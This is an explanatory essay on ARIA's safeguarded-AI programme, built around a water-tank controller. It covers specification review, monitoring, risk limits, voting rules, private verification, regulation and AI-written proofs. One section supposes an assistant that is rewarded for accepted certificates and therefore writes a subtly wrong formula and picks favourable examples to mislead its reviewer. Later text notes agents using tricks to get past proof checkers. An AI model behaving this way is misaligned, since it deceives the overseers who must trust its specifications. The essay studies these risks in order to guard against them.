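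Cyrus Omar's group at the University of Michigan approaches the problem through programming languages. Its environment, Hazel, uses types to analyse unfinished programs. Most programming tools treat an unfinished line as an error, and many of their features stop working until the author completes it. *Totally Live Programming with Hazel* (Omar, Blinn and Moon, 2024) explains that Hazel's editor inserts a "hole" wherever something is missing, so the program always has a structure. Hazel can then check and even run the parts around the hole.

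For the tank, this suggests that an assistant should leave a hole where it would otherwise guess:

P(|x| ≥ 10 at some hour up to [hours?]) ≤ 0.02

The hole's type requires a number of hours. While the hole is empty, software could still report that the present certificate works for any value up to 42, but the owner would have to fill the hole before anyone called the specification complete. Omar also describes "livelits", small graphical controls that write the underlying code. A slider for the hours could show the bound rising from 1.56% to 2.12% as the owner moves it. This wouldn't help if the assistant filled the hole without asking the owner, so the tool would need a rule about which holes only a person may fill.

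*Hazel Deriver* (Zhong and Omar, 2025), a related tool from the same group, is an editor that helps students construct formal derivations step by step, with immediate feedback. A preliminary study with former students suggested that it made the task feel easier and improved their understanding. But constructing a derivation is a different skill from spotting errors in someone else's specification, and people may find a task easier without making fewer mistakes.

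The same concern applies to ARIA's plan to judge the interfaces by user reviews. Reviewers can like a tool that lets errors through, because they don't know which errors they missed. A harder test would plant mistakes such as the 24 hours in a set of specifications and count how many the reviewers find with and without the tool. The TiCoder study did something close to this for code.

### Watching the system while it runs

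In run-time monitoring, software can compare the readings with the world model's predictions, but someone has to decide what to do about a mismatch. How the interface displays the mismatch therefore matters as much as how the software calculates it.

Suppose the tank leaks three centimetres an hour while the network is running. The network pumps water in to compensate, and the level settles about six centimetres below target. An operator who sees only the level has little reason to worry. The gap between the predicted and measured levels is more informative, because it averages three centimetres every hour. The certificate is valid only if disturbances average zero, so its 1.56% figure no longer applies. The display should warn the operator that the guarantee has lapsed because the tank is losing water.

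An alarm that goes off too often is little use either. With a threshold of three centimetres from the predicted reading, a healthy tank triggers the alarm about once every 15 days. An operator with 100 such tanks would get six or seven false alarms a day and might soon ignore them. Raising the threshold to four centimetres reduces the operator's false alarms to about one a week. But the leak then has only a 16% chance of setting off the alarm each hour, so it goes unreported for about six hours on average.

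Averaging the last four gaps works much better. Ordinary disturbances mostly cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of half a centimetre, so the three-centimetre leak is six standard deviations from normal. Averaging delays detection by a few hours, which is acceptable for a slow leak but not for a burst pipe, so the operator's screen needs to show both the latest gap and the average.

This kind of monitoring would not reveal the owner's missing day, because the water behaves on Sunday just as the model predicts. The display could show when the guarantee expires, in this case midnight on Saturday. If the water is one centimetre off target at that point, the certificate gives a new bound for Sunday of (0.01 + 0.56)/100 = 0.57%, and software could renew the guarantee automatically. If the level were too far off for a renewal, though, nobody would be in the building to see the warning.

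### Can the assistant mislead its reviewer?

An assistant that writes the formula, explains it and chooses the examples controls everything the owner sees. If training rewarded it for accepted certificates, it may also have a reason to get the formula wrong, because the 24-hour version passes at 1.56% and the 48-hour version fails at 2.12%. The assistant could write 24, describe it as "the weekend", and show a hundred simulated Saturdays. Every number on the screen would be correct, but the formula would cover only one day of the weekend. An honest assistant that guessed badly could produce the same screen, so the owner could not tell whether the error was deliberate.

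ARIA bets that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work without anyone trusting them blindly. This is fairly safe for proofs, which a checker can verify, but specifications have no such checker. Permissions help only partly, because an assistant that drafts specifications must be allowed to write them, though the owner can keep the right to approve them.

One check is to have a second AI system explain the formula without seeing the conversation or the first system's account. This should catch many accidental errors. It is less reliable when the two systems had similar training, because they may misread the same phrase in the same way, and less reliable still if they can coordinate.

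Ordinary software is a better safeguard for the tasks it can handle. A fixed program can write the paraphrase, and a simulator can produce the sample runs. A fixed rule can choose which runs to show, so that the assistant can't select only favourable ones. The rule could pick runs near the edges of the specification, such as a flood in the last hour it covers and another in the hour after that.

A fixed program can also remove TiCoder's dependence on candidates from the same model. If every candidate formula contains 24, they all give the same result for Sunday, so the tool generates no question about it. A program that doubles each number in the formula in turn would produce a 48-hour version without needing any information about weekends. The owner would then get a question about a Sunday flood, preferably before seeing the assistant's explanation.

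These safeguards seem strong for a formula with two or three numbers. A full waterworks might need hundreds of conditions, each with several possible alterations, and no owner will answer thousands of questions. Lahiri lists choosing what to ask as an open problem and suggests ranking specifications by how many bugs each is likely to prevent. If an AI system does the ranking, it can put the most important question at the end of the list. A fixed ranking is harder to manipulate but will waste more of the owner's time.

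Altering a formula also produces questions only about things the formula already mentions, so none of them will be about the neighbour's cellar. The neighbour would mention the cellar immediately, but the software's questions go only to the owner.

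## Sociotechnical integration: who sets the limits and who can rely on the proof

The tank's owner chose the 2% limit alone, although a flood would reach other people's cellars. If the neighbours get a say, somebody has to decide how to combine their preferred limits with the owner's. And if the owner buys the controller from a company that keeps its network secret, everyone on the street needs a reason to believe a proof about a network they can't inspect.

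### Risk limits as curves

The 2% limit treats every failure alike, whether the water floods one cellar or a whole street. Safety regulators often use an F-N curve instead. For every number N, the curve shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a plant is acceptable if its curve stays below the line everywhere.

The slope of the line expresses how much worse a large accident is than several small ones. The traditional Dutch guideline for chemical plants is F ≤ 0.001/N² for accidents that kill ten or more people. It allows ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, but a hundred or more only once in 10 million years. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter when the number of deaths rises tenfold, whereas with N instead of N² it would become only ten times stricter.

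British nuclear inspectors expect a plant to keep the chance of an accident that kills a hundred or more people below one in 100,000 per year, with a goal of one in 10 million. Aircraft certification uses a coarser scheme that sorts failures by severity. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours.

The tank's certificate already supports a curve. The argument that bounded the risk of a one-metre deviation works for smaller deviations L (in decimetres) too:

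P(|x| ≥ L at some hour up to 24) ≤ 1.56/L²

The chance of being half a metre off target is therefore at most 6.2%, and the chance of being a metre off is at most 1.56%. A specification could limit both. To turn these probabilities into an F-N curve, somebody would also have to estimate how many people a flood of each size would kill.

In its 2024 call for sociotechnical projects, ARIA asked for ways to draw up such curves for high-stakes AI. This is hard partly because nuclear engineers estimate F from the recorded failure rates of pumps and valves, while a new AI system has no such record and its next version may behave differently. The frequency of attacks also isn't stable, because attackers try harder when they expect to succeed.

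Copies of one AI system can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 towns run the same network, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a flood that kills one person. If the floods are independent, one person dies about every thousand years, and two almost never die at once. If a shared flaw causes all the floods on the same day, there is a one-in-a-million chance per year of a thousand deaths. The average number of deaths is the same, but the shared flaw exceeds the Dutch line a thousandfold. Each town's certificate would be identical in both cases, so somebody has to assess the risk across all the towns together.

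Proofs may also be too weak for limits this strict. A limit of one in 100,000 per year works out to a daily risk of about 3 in 100 million for the tank, and the proven bound of 1.56% is more than half a million times higher. A regulator can only go by what somebody has shown, even though the tank's true risk is far below the limit.

### Combining conflicting limits

Suppose the people on the street form three equal groups, which accept daily risks of 1%, 2% and 5%. Under a median rule the limit is 2%, and the controller passes with its proven 1.56%. If the limit is instead the strictest of the three, 1%, the controller fails, even though the network, the world model and the proof are the same.

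With the median, a group gains nothing by exaggerating. If the strictest group claims to accept only 0%, or the most tolerant group claims to accept 20%, the median is still 2%. The average is easier to manipulate, since the claim of 20% would raise it from 2.67% to 7.67%. If the strictest limit decides, any group can stop the project by demanding 0%.

Bargaining solutions depend on what each side would get without an agreement. John Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose a limit of r% is worth 5 − r to the group that wants 1%, and r − 1 to the group that wants 5%, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The product (5 − r)(r − 1) is largest at r = 3, so the controller passes. Now suppose the stricter group could go to court and expects a result worth 3 to it. Its gain from agreeing falls to 2 − r, the product is largest at r = 1.5,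 and the controller narrowly fails. This may be a realistic picture of negotiation, but it makes the tank's safety limit depend on how well a group expects to do in court.

Deliberation lets people change their minds before they vote. ARIA cites Polis, software that maps the opinions of large groups, as one existing tool. On this street, a discussion might bring up the certificate with V(x) = x⁴. All three groups would accept its bound of about 0.014%, so this better proof would end the dispute without a vote. Deliberation takes time, though, and whoever chairs the meeting and picks the experts can influence the outcome.

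ARIA funds a project on aggregating safety preferences, led by Markus Brill, a computer scientist who works on voting. He co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which addresses which options a society should consent to and leaves the final choice among them for later. Each voter reports how good each option is and which options are acceptable. Dong and colleagues study three reasons to withhold consent: too few people accept the option, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

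A society can set an approval threshold to rule out options with too little support. Two thirds of the street accept the 1.56% controller, so it passes a majority threshold but fails a 90% one. Dong and colleagues prove that thresholds are the only rules that assess each option independently, treat voters and equivalent options equally, and never reject an option because it gained approval. But a threshold can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from strong objections shared by one minority.

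The rule for protecting minorities gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members reject it and prefer more than 1 − s of the options to it. Suppose the street can choose among controllers with proven risks of 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.56%. The strictest group is a third of the voters, so it must prefer more than two thirds of the options to any option it blocks. It prefers three of the four to the 1.56% controller, so it can block that controller.

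Now the vendor adds a controller with a 4% risk to the list. The group prefers only three of the five options (60%) to the 1.56% controller, so it can no longer veto that controller. It can still veto the 4% controller, so nobody will install it, but adding it to the list has cleared the 1.56% controller of the group's veto. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some of the power that the rule was meant to give to voters.

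Dong and colleagues recommend a variant in which a minority's power to block an option shrinks as more people approve of that option, combined with a rule against options that are clearly worse than others. For the tank, the second rule might be enough to decide. If all three groups accept the 0.3% controller, it is hard to justify one that a third of the street rejects.

### Objections to aggregating preferences

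Any way of combining preferences contains a view about fairness. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about equal weighting, consensus, protecting the worst-off and several other rules. A neighbour who loses under the median rule may well ask who chose it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that the mathematics of voting at least makes such assumptions explicit, so people can compare them. Someone could still pick a rule for the result it gives. The neighbours could prevent this by agreeing on the rule before the vendor publishes the 1.56%.

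Majority preferences can also contradict each other. Suppose controller A is the safest, B the cheapest and C the quietest. One group ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and a third C, A, B. Two of the three groups then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can avoid every fault of this general kind. A single risk limit avoids the problem if everyone prefers limits closer to their own ideal, because the median ideal then beats every alternative in a majority vote, but specifications with several conflicting goals remain subject to it.

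Equal votes can be unfair when the danger is unequal, because the household directly below the tank has the same vote as one at the top of the hill. Giving the lower household more weight raises the question of how much, and people further downstream may have no vote at all. These are serious problems, but the existing arrangement is even less fair, because the tank's owner set the limit without asking anyone. This is a mild example of a problem described in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which points out that many AI systems have no way to take the preferences of affected people into account and compares this to an extreme form of dictatorship.

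Some protections should perhaps not depend on a vote. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads ARIA's project on law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal he and his colleagues published that year, that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. Human agents already have a legal duty of this kind, and the law of agency relies on it to stop employers from profiting by harming others. Such a duty could help with harms that a specification omits. For example, a controller that pumps surplus water into the neighbour's cellar satisfies the tank's specification, even though the neighbour could probably sue.

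*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) objects that laws written for people may not prevent harm from machines. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) agrees that law-abiding agents could still do damage, but notes that the law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, whose abilities also exceed those of any person. Formal verification faces a further difficulty because most of the law needs a judge to interpret it. Engineers can translate a fixed legal limit on discharges into a specification, but nobody has a formula for "reasonable care".

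### Does the proof concern the system in use?

Even when the whole street agrees on a limit, an insurer or regulator has to decide whether to rely on the certificate. The vendor could prove a property of one network and install another. Honest vendors create the same mismatch when they update the software and forget to renew the certificate.

A cryptographic commitment helps prevent this. It is a short string that the vendor calculates from the network and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the network, and the vendor can't later find a different network that matches it. If the certificate includes the commitment, the vendor can't quietly transfer the proof to another network.

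The pump could still run a different controller from the one that was verified. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. The tank's controller produces one correction an hour, so each correction could come with such a proof, and the pump could reject any correction without one. The proof would not show that the sensor reading was right or that the pump moved the correct amount of water, so somebody would still have to check both at the waterworks.

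The same article describes proofs about training. Some show that a developer carried out every training step on the committed data, while others show only that the training had some property, such as adding enough noise to protect the people in the data. The tank's owner doesn't need either kind, because the certificate holds however the vendor trained the network, but a privacy regulator might.

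### Checking a proof about a secret network

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. A simplified tank controller shows how this can work. Suppose the network computes

u(x) = −a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

where a and b are trade secrets. If both lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the network stays within 0.1 of −0.5x over the permitted range, as the tank's certificate requires. The vendor writes a in thousandths as a whole number v, chooses a random number r, and publishes

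C = gᵛ · hʳ

where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. Multiplying two such commitments adds the numbers inside them, and dividing subtracts. Anyone can therefore divide C by g⁴⁹⁰ to get a commitment to v − 490, without knowing v. The vendor then adds a range proof, a standard tool which shows that the hidden number lies between 0 and 20. The neighbours now know that a is between 0.49 and 0.51. The vendor does the same for b.

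Real networks have many layers and curved functions, which make the proof much larger. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that applies zero-knowledge proofs to bound propagation. The vendor first runs the propagation on its own computers, which keeps the slow search for good straight-line bounds outside the cryptography. The zero-knowledge proof then only has to show that the chosen lines are valid, which takes four inequalities for each pair of lines, and that the vendor combined them correctly.

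PANDA can prove local robustness for networks with more than 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, and the proof takes ten seconds to check. Zhong and colleagues compare this with earlier work on a related fairness property, which could handle only about 100 parameters. The control networks in the verification competition have at most about 4,000, so size alone would not rule them out. But each proof covers only the area around one agreed input, and linear bounds may be too loose to certify a safe network. PANDA also converts all numbers to integers, so anyone relying on the proof should ask whether the installed network rounds the same way.

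ARIA's project on private verification addresses the problem at the level of whole systems. Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham lead it with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026), the specification and the certificate are public, but the system is secret. The certificate is a ranking function, like the one used in Giacobbe's earlier work to prove that the buffer always fills again. Anyone can use it to work out which moves between states would break the proof. The vendor then shows that the secret system makes none of these moves.

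This method needs no assumptions about the system's structure, but the vendor's work grows with the square of the number of states. In two hours it could handle about 4,000 states. Berrang and colleagues have another method for systems whose rules are linear inequalities over whole numbers. For each rule, the vendor proves that it knows suitable multipliers, much like those in the tank's solver example, and then combines thousands of these proofs into one. This method handled about two million states in the same time. The test cases, which included a protocol for opening internet connections and a scheduling algorithm, were all far simpler than a power grid.

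Neither PANDA nor the model-checking methods handle probabilities, so neither could prove the tank's 2% limit alone. They may not have to, because only the lemma about the network involves secret numbers, and anybody can check the rest of the certificate. A system like PANDA could prove that lemma if the vendor split the range of water levels into many short intervals.

Privacy can fail even if the cryptography works. In the simplified example, the neighbours learn a and b to within about 2%, which is enough to build a nearly identical controller. Berrang and colleagues warn that a public specification or certificate may reveal the secret system, and they consider preventing this an open problem. A vendor could publish a vaguer lemma, but that would weaken the risk bound.

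Zero-knowledge proofs also add to the trusted base. Their soundness holds only against a cheater with limited computing power, and large quantum computers could break the commitments in this example. Some schemes begin with a setup step that uses a secret number. Anyone who keeps a copy of that number can forge proofs, so the neighbours have to trust that every copy was destroyed.

Confidential computing is an alternative that relies on hardware. A processor runs the checker in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read, then signs a statement of the program it ran and the result. The vendor feeds in the secret network, and the neighbours see only the signed statement. Because the checker runs as an ordinary program, this is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and works with any existing verifier, including those that use branch-and-bound. But everyone has to trust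 the chip and its maker. In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that sign such statements. The tank's vendor would have access to the server and a motive to forge a statement, so a neutral party should probably run the machine.

### ARIA's six projects

ARIA chose six teams for its sociotechnical area. The right-hand column applies each project's theme to the tank.

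| Project | Leads | What it might settle for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI | Whether the controller must respect the neighbours' legal rights when the specification omits them |
| Field building for better formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute | How to describe what the street values, beyond a percentage |
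| Aggregating safety preferences | Markus Brill, University of Warwick | Which limit follows from 1%, 2% and 5% |
| Deliberative AI specifications and infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation | How the street discusses the limit before deciding |
| Privacy-preserving AI safety verification | Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang | How to check a secret network |
| AI-enabled governance models for advanced AI research organisations | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations | How to make the company that builds the controller take outsiders into account |

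ARIA said it would judge the projects by whether they shaped the design and use of safeguarded AI during and after the programme. The papers by Dong and colleagues and by Berrang and colleagues provide what ARIA had asked for under the headings of mathematical theories and algorithms. Both are some way from use, and neither includes a case in which a real community set a risk limit and a checker then applied it. O'Keefe's proposal has at least prompted debate among other legal scholars.

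The project on research organisations lost the most obvious user of its decision procedures when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in November 2025, eight months after the projects were due to start. ARIA had hoped that the non-profit at the centre of that area would write the procedures into its bylaws, and that sociotechnical teams would look for weaknesses in the non-profit's governance. Other AI developers could still adopt the procedures, but ARIA can't require them to.

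ARIA also planned a second phase to evaluate the effects of safeguarded AI on society, with its own call for proposals expected around late 2026. That call doesn't appear to have opened, since ARIA's programme page listed only the cybersecurity call as open in early December 2026. In May, ARIA had already described its tooling work, which includes the sociotechnical area, as fully funded, so it is unclear whether the £1 million for this phase is still available. The delay is sensible because ARIA wanted to wait until the technology had taken shape, and it is hard to measure the social effects of a toolkit that few people use. But the programme ends in a year, which leaves little time to act on any findings.

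### Do regulators recognise proofs?

Aviation regulators already accept proofs about conventional software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has had a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, since 2011. DO-333 lets a manufacturer use proofs in place of some tests, and Airbus has done so. The manufacturer must justify the method and show that the proof applies to the program that will run on the aircraft.

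Learned components fit this system badly. DO-178C calls for engineers to trace every piece of code back to a requirement, but the individual weights in a neural network have no requirements of their own. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a network is stable and robust. Developers could therefore use bound propagation as evidence, but the guidance gives them no general right to replace tests with a proof.

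The limit of one failure in a billion flight hours applies to aircraft systems, and regulators don't ask manufacturers to calculate a failure rate for software. They require a more rigorous development process when a failure would be more dangerous. The approval process therefore also has no obvious place for a certificate like the tank's, whether it proves that a controller fails with a probability of at most 1.56% or at most one in a billion.

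The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, seems more compatible with numerical limits. It classifies AI safety components in the water supply as high-risk, so it could cover the tank's controller. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A 2% limit could be one such threshold, and a certificate could be part of the evidence that the controller meets it.

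But the Act gives a formal proof no special status. A system that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, whereas a provider that offers a proof has to argue that its system complies, unless a standard recognises such proofs. For water supply, the Act also lets providers assess their own systems, so no outside body has to read the proof before the controller goes on sale. And the Act doesn't say how to decide which risk is acceptable, the question that divided the street.

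Zero-knowledge proofs might be useful for the few kinds of system that do need an outside assessor. Under the Act, assessors can demand access to a trained model only after other reasonable checks have proved insufficient. A vendor could argue that a zero-knowledge proof is one of those checks, but the argument would be new and an assessor might reject it.

### Authority borrowed from mathematics

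Suppose the vendor puts up a sign at the waterworks reading "Mathematically proven safe." A sound checker did accept the proof, but the sign omits the 2% limit and the assumption about disturbances. A third of the street's residents never accepted the 2% limit, and no theorem can show that they were wrong. But they may now find it harder to object, because they seem to be disputing mathematics.

This worry is reasonable, but without the proof the choice would be just as contested, and the neighbours would have no figure to dispute. Having a figure probably helps them only if they can do something about it. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA asks which institutions could keep such decisions accountable and open to challenge. A certificate could support those institutions by listing the limit, the rule that produced it, the people consulted and the share who disagreed.

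Secrecy makes a certificate harder to challenge. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the network while the limit and the world model stay public, which would be enough for the tank. But in the scheme by Berrang and colleagues, the whole system under analysis is secret. If a vendor included the disturbances in that system, the neighbours would learn that the tank meets the 2% limit but not what the vendor had assumed about the water. A neighbour who measured a standard deviation of two centimetres could show that the certificate's bound rises to 2.28%, above the limit, but only if the vendor had published its assumed figure of one centimetre.

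## Verified software as a test of the whole approach

ARIA's first applications are ordinary programs, such as software that lets an engineer log in to a waterworks from home. In May 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security software of this kind with AI's help and to prove that it works. Some of the suggested targets concern AI, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights, but these don't require a proof about what a neural network will output.

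### Why ARIA began with cybersecurity

AI has made attacks easier. ARIA's call gives two examples from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders have to secure every way in because an attacker needs only one that works.

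ARIA argues that attackers have this advantage only because of how people build software today. A network attacker can only send data to a program, which is a clearer boundary than most physical systems have. If engineers specify everything the program may do and prove that no input can make it do anything else, the attacker has no flaw left to find.

The argument covers only what ARIA calls "pure cyber". It leaves out attacks that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with the supply chain, or measure a chip's power use to work out a secret key. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the damage. ARIA replies that defenders could then concentrate on the other attacks. But attackers could also shift to those, so the real saving might be smaller.

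The tank shows what verified software can add to a guarantee. Its certificate assumes that the pump follows the network's commands. Suppose an intruder has a 0.5% chance each day of taking over the pump's computer and flooding the street. The total risk is then at most

1.56% + 0.5% = 2.06%

which is above the owner's limit. If verified software blocked 30% of those attacks, the bound would fall to 1.91% and the tank would pass. Nobody would have to change the network or its certificate. But no proof about the pump's software can lower the 1.56%, which depends on the network and the water.

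It is also easier to prove something about a program than about a neural network, even when AI wrote the program. Every instruction in a program has a defined meaning, and most security properties don't involve probabilities. If a proof fails, the AI system can rewrite the program to make it easier to reason about. Engineers can't rewrite a network's weights this way, so they can only retrain the network and hope that the new one is easier to verify.

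### seL4 and HACMS

People have verified serious software without AI, but slowly. The seL4 kernel controls which programs on a computer may use which parts of its memory. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished the main proof, about 200,000 lines long, that the kernel's C code does what its formal specification requires. According to ARIA, the work took roughly 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take 2,900 person-years.

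The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code were correct. Researchers later extended the proof to the kernel's compiled code on some processors, and proved that the kernel keeps programs from interfering with each other without permission.

DARPA's HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) tested whether this kind of isolation would stop real attackers. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, originally led it. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 underneath the helicopter's software and rewrote critical parts in languages that rule out common memory errors. Professional attackers then had six weeks to compromise the helicopter, starting with control of one part of its onboard computer, but they couldn't get out of that part or disrupt the flight.

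Much of the helicopter's software remained unverified, including the ordinary Linux system that ran less critical functions. The engineers relied on the verified kernel to stop any damage there from spreading. Nobody proved that the flight controller would keep the helicopter from hitting a hillside. HACMS is therefore good evidence that verification can keep intruders away from a controller, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove the controller itself safe.

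The attack exercise was still worth running, because it tested things the proof assumed. Six weeks without a break-in can't rule out a flaw, but they make an obvious mistake in the assumptions less likely.

### How well AI writes proofs about programs

In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on what they call vericoding, in which the model receives a formal specification and must write a program and its proof. Work from late 2026 mostly concerns a narrower task, proving a given statement about a program. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents the EasyProver system and tests it on four benchmarks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes AI agents working on a fifth benchmark, and *ProofCoder* (2026) compares several systems on conditions taken from SV-COMP, a yearly software verification competition.

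| Benchmark | Task | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, 12,504 specifications | Write a program and its proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| SV-COMP, 200 lemmas | Prove a condition about a program | 12% to 43% for earlier systems, 55.5% for a newer one |
| VERINA, 189 tasks | Prove a statement about a program | 100% |
| AlgoVeri, 77 tasks | The same | 100% |
| NTP4VC, 600 tasks | The same | 99.5% |
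| CLEVER, 143 tasks | The same | 79% |
| VeriContest | The same | 100% |

The differences within the first row probably come from the tools. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of it. By late 2026, AI systems were solving nearly every problem on several Lean benchmarks. The tasks differ too much to compare the percentages directly, but it is hard to explain the whole change by those differences.

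EasyProver's proofs count only if they leave the original statement unchanged, have no gaps and use only permitted axioms. These rules exclude the tricks that AI agents have used to get past checkers. On NTP4VC, nine of the 597 solved tasks were false statements, and EasyProver proved the negation of each. These proofs are useful because they expose mistakes in a specification or program before anyone relies on it.

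Better models explain only part of the progress. The AutoRocq system solved 70 of the 200 SV-COMP lemmas with GPT-4.1 and 86 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A newer setup using the same Sonnet model solved 111, and the average cost fell from 68 to 52 cents per lemma. Nearly all of the increase from 86 to 111 came from loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true each time a loop repeats. This supports ARIA's decision to keep funding tools and leave the models to companies.

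On VeriContest, the median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. The benchmark's creators had found that writing proofs was the main obstacle for leading models, but it was no longer the main obstacle with feedback from Lean. Memorisation can't explain the result, because nobody had proved these theorems in Lean before. The team, which also verifies code for customers, doesn't yet know how well the method works when somebody has to write the specification from scratch. In one breakdown of EasyProver's results, the proof rate falls from 66.7% on easy problems to 37.6% on hard ones.

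Larger projects show more clearly how much help people still provide. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse data. Lean FRO (2026) reports that the work produced 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies. Reasoning about calls between functions took him two days.

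*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, into Lean in six weeks. The original took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof, according to ARIA. The agents had that proof to work from, so their job was much easier than writing the original.

Proofs that take little human effort can also make specifications easier to review. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents prove properties of cryptographic code in the form programmers wrote it. The researchers keep each specification close to the published standard, even when that makes the proof longer. With human provers, they might have chosen a specification that made the proof easier but was harder to recognise as the standard.

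Proofs get long, especially when they reach machine code. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. Its proofs for two types of processor come to 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or about 75 lines of proof per line of code. An earlier version needed 45 lines of proof per line of code, and the proofs grew fastest when the developers added features to make the translated code faster. The first seL4 proof had about 20 lines per line of code, but it covered only the source code, not the machine code.

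### What Google DeepMind proved about Signal

The largest of these projects concerns the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that AI agents in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system had verified the protocol's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

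The proof covers libsignal, the software library that implements the protocol, compiled for Linux on Arm processors. Libnanews' *Signal* describes the protocol's two main parts. The first lets two phones agree on an initial shared secret, even if one is offline. The second keeps replacing the encryption keys, so a thief who copies a key can't use it to read older messages. The thief also eventually loses the ability to read new messages, unless they still have access to the phone.

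Because the proof applies to the compiled library, it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It still relies on about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe how the processor works, which is nearly three times the length of the seL4 kernel. It also assumes that the basic cryptographic operations behave as stated, so a mistake in the code for one of them could go undetected. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app, other kinds of device or malicious additions to the app.

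People decided what to verify and gave the agents written instructions for each role. Agents first wrote definitions of the processor's instructions, memory and system calls. Researchers and AI models then wrote the security specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), which quotes DeepMind's announcement, adds that agents later audited the proof and marked 1% of the codebase for people to examine.

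The short description of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement mentions more than three million lines of proof, but press accounts of the full work give about 6.5 million. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* divides that total into 1.2 million lines about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million connecting it to the machine code. If the 1% refers to the full total, people had about 65,000 lines to examine, which is a lot for a four-week project. The accounts don't describe how thoroughly those lines were examined.

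The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. They also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved the copy insecure. Two bugs are a small sample, but a proof of insecurity is stronger evidence than a failed proof of security, which might only mean that the agents stopped too early. The test doesn't show whether the specifications are complete. If nobody had specified that a certain piece of information must stay secret, the agents would not have been directed to check whether it leaked.

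DeepMind claims that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol by any method. The project had a head start because, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. That work belongs to Signal Shot, a public project launched in April 2026 that aims to verify the whole app. Google hasn't disclosed what its own project cost, so outsiders can't tell whether the method is cheaper than employing experts or only faster.

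Most of the researchers' effort went into specifications. They concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", which matches ARIA's expectation that human attention will shift to specifications and assumptions. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said he didn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, and compared that to sitting an exam you have set yourself.

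However, the agents helped with the goals and drafted the description of the processor. A mistake in that description could make millions of lines of valid proof apply to a processor that doesn't exist. Engineers can at least look for such mistakes by running the same instructions on a real chip.

### ARIA's cybersecurity projects

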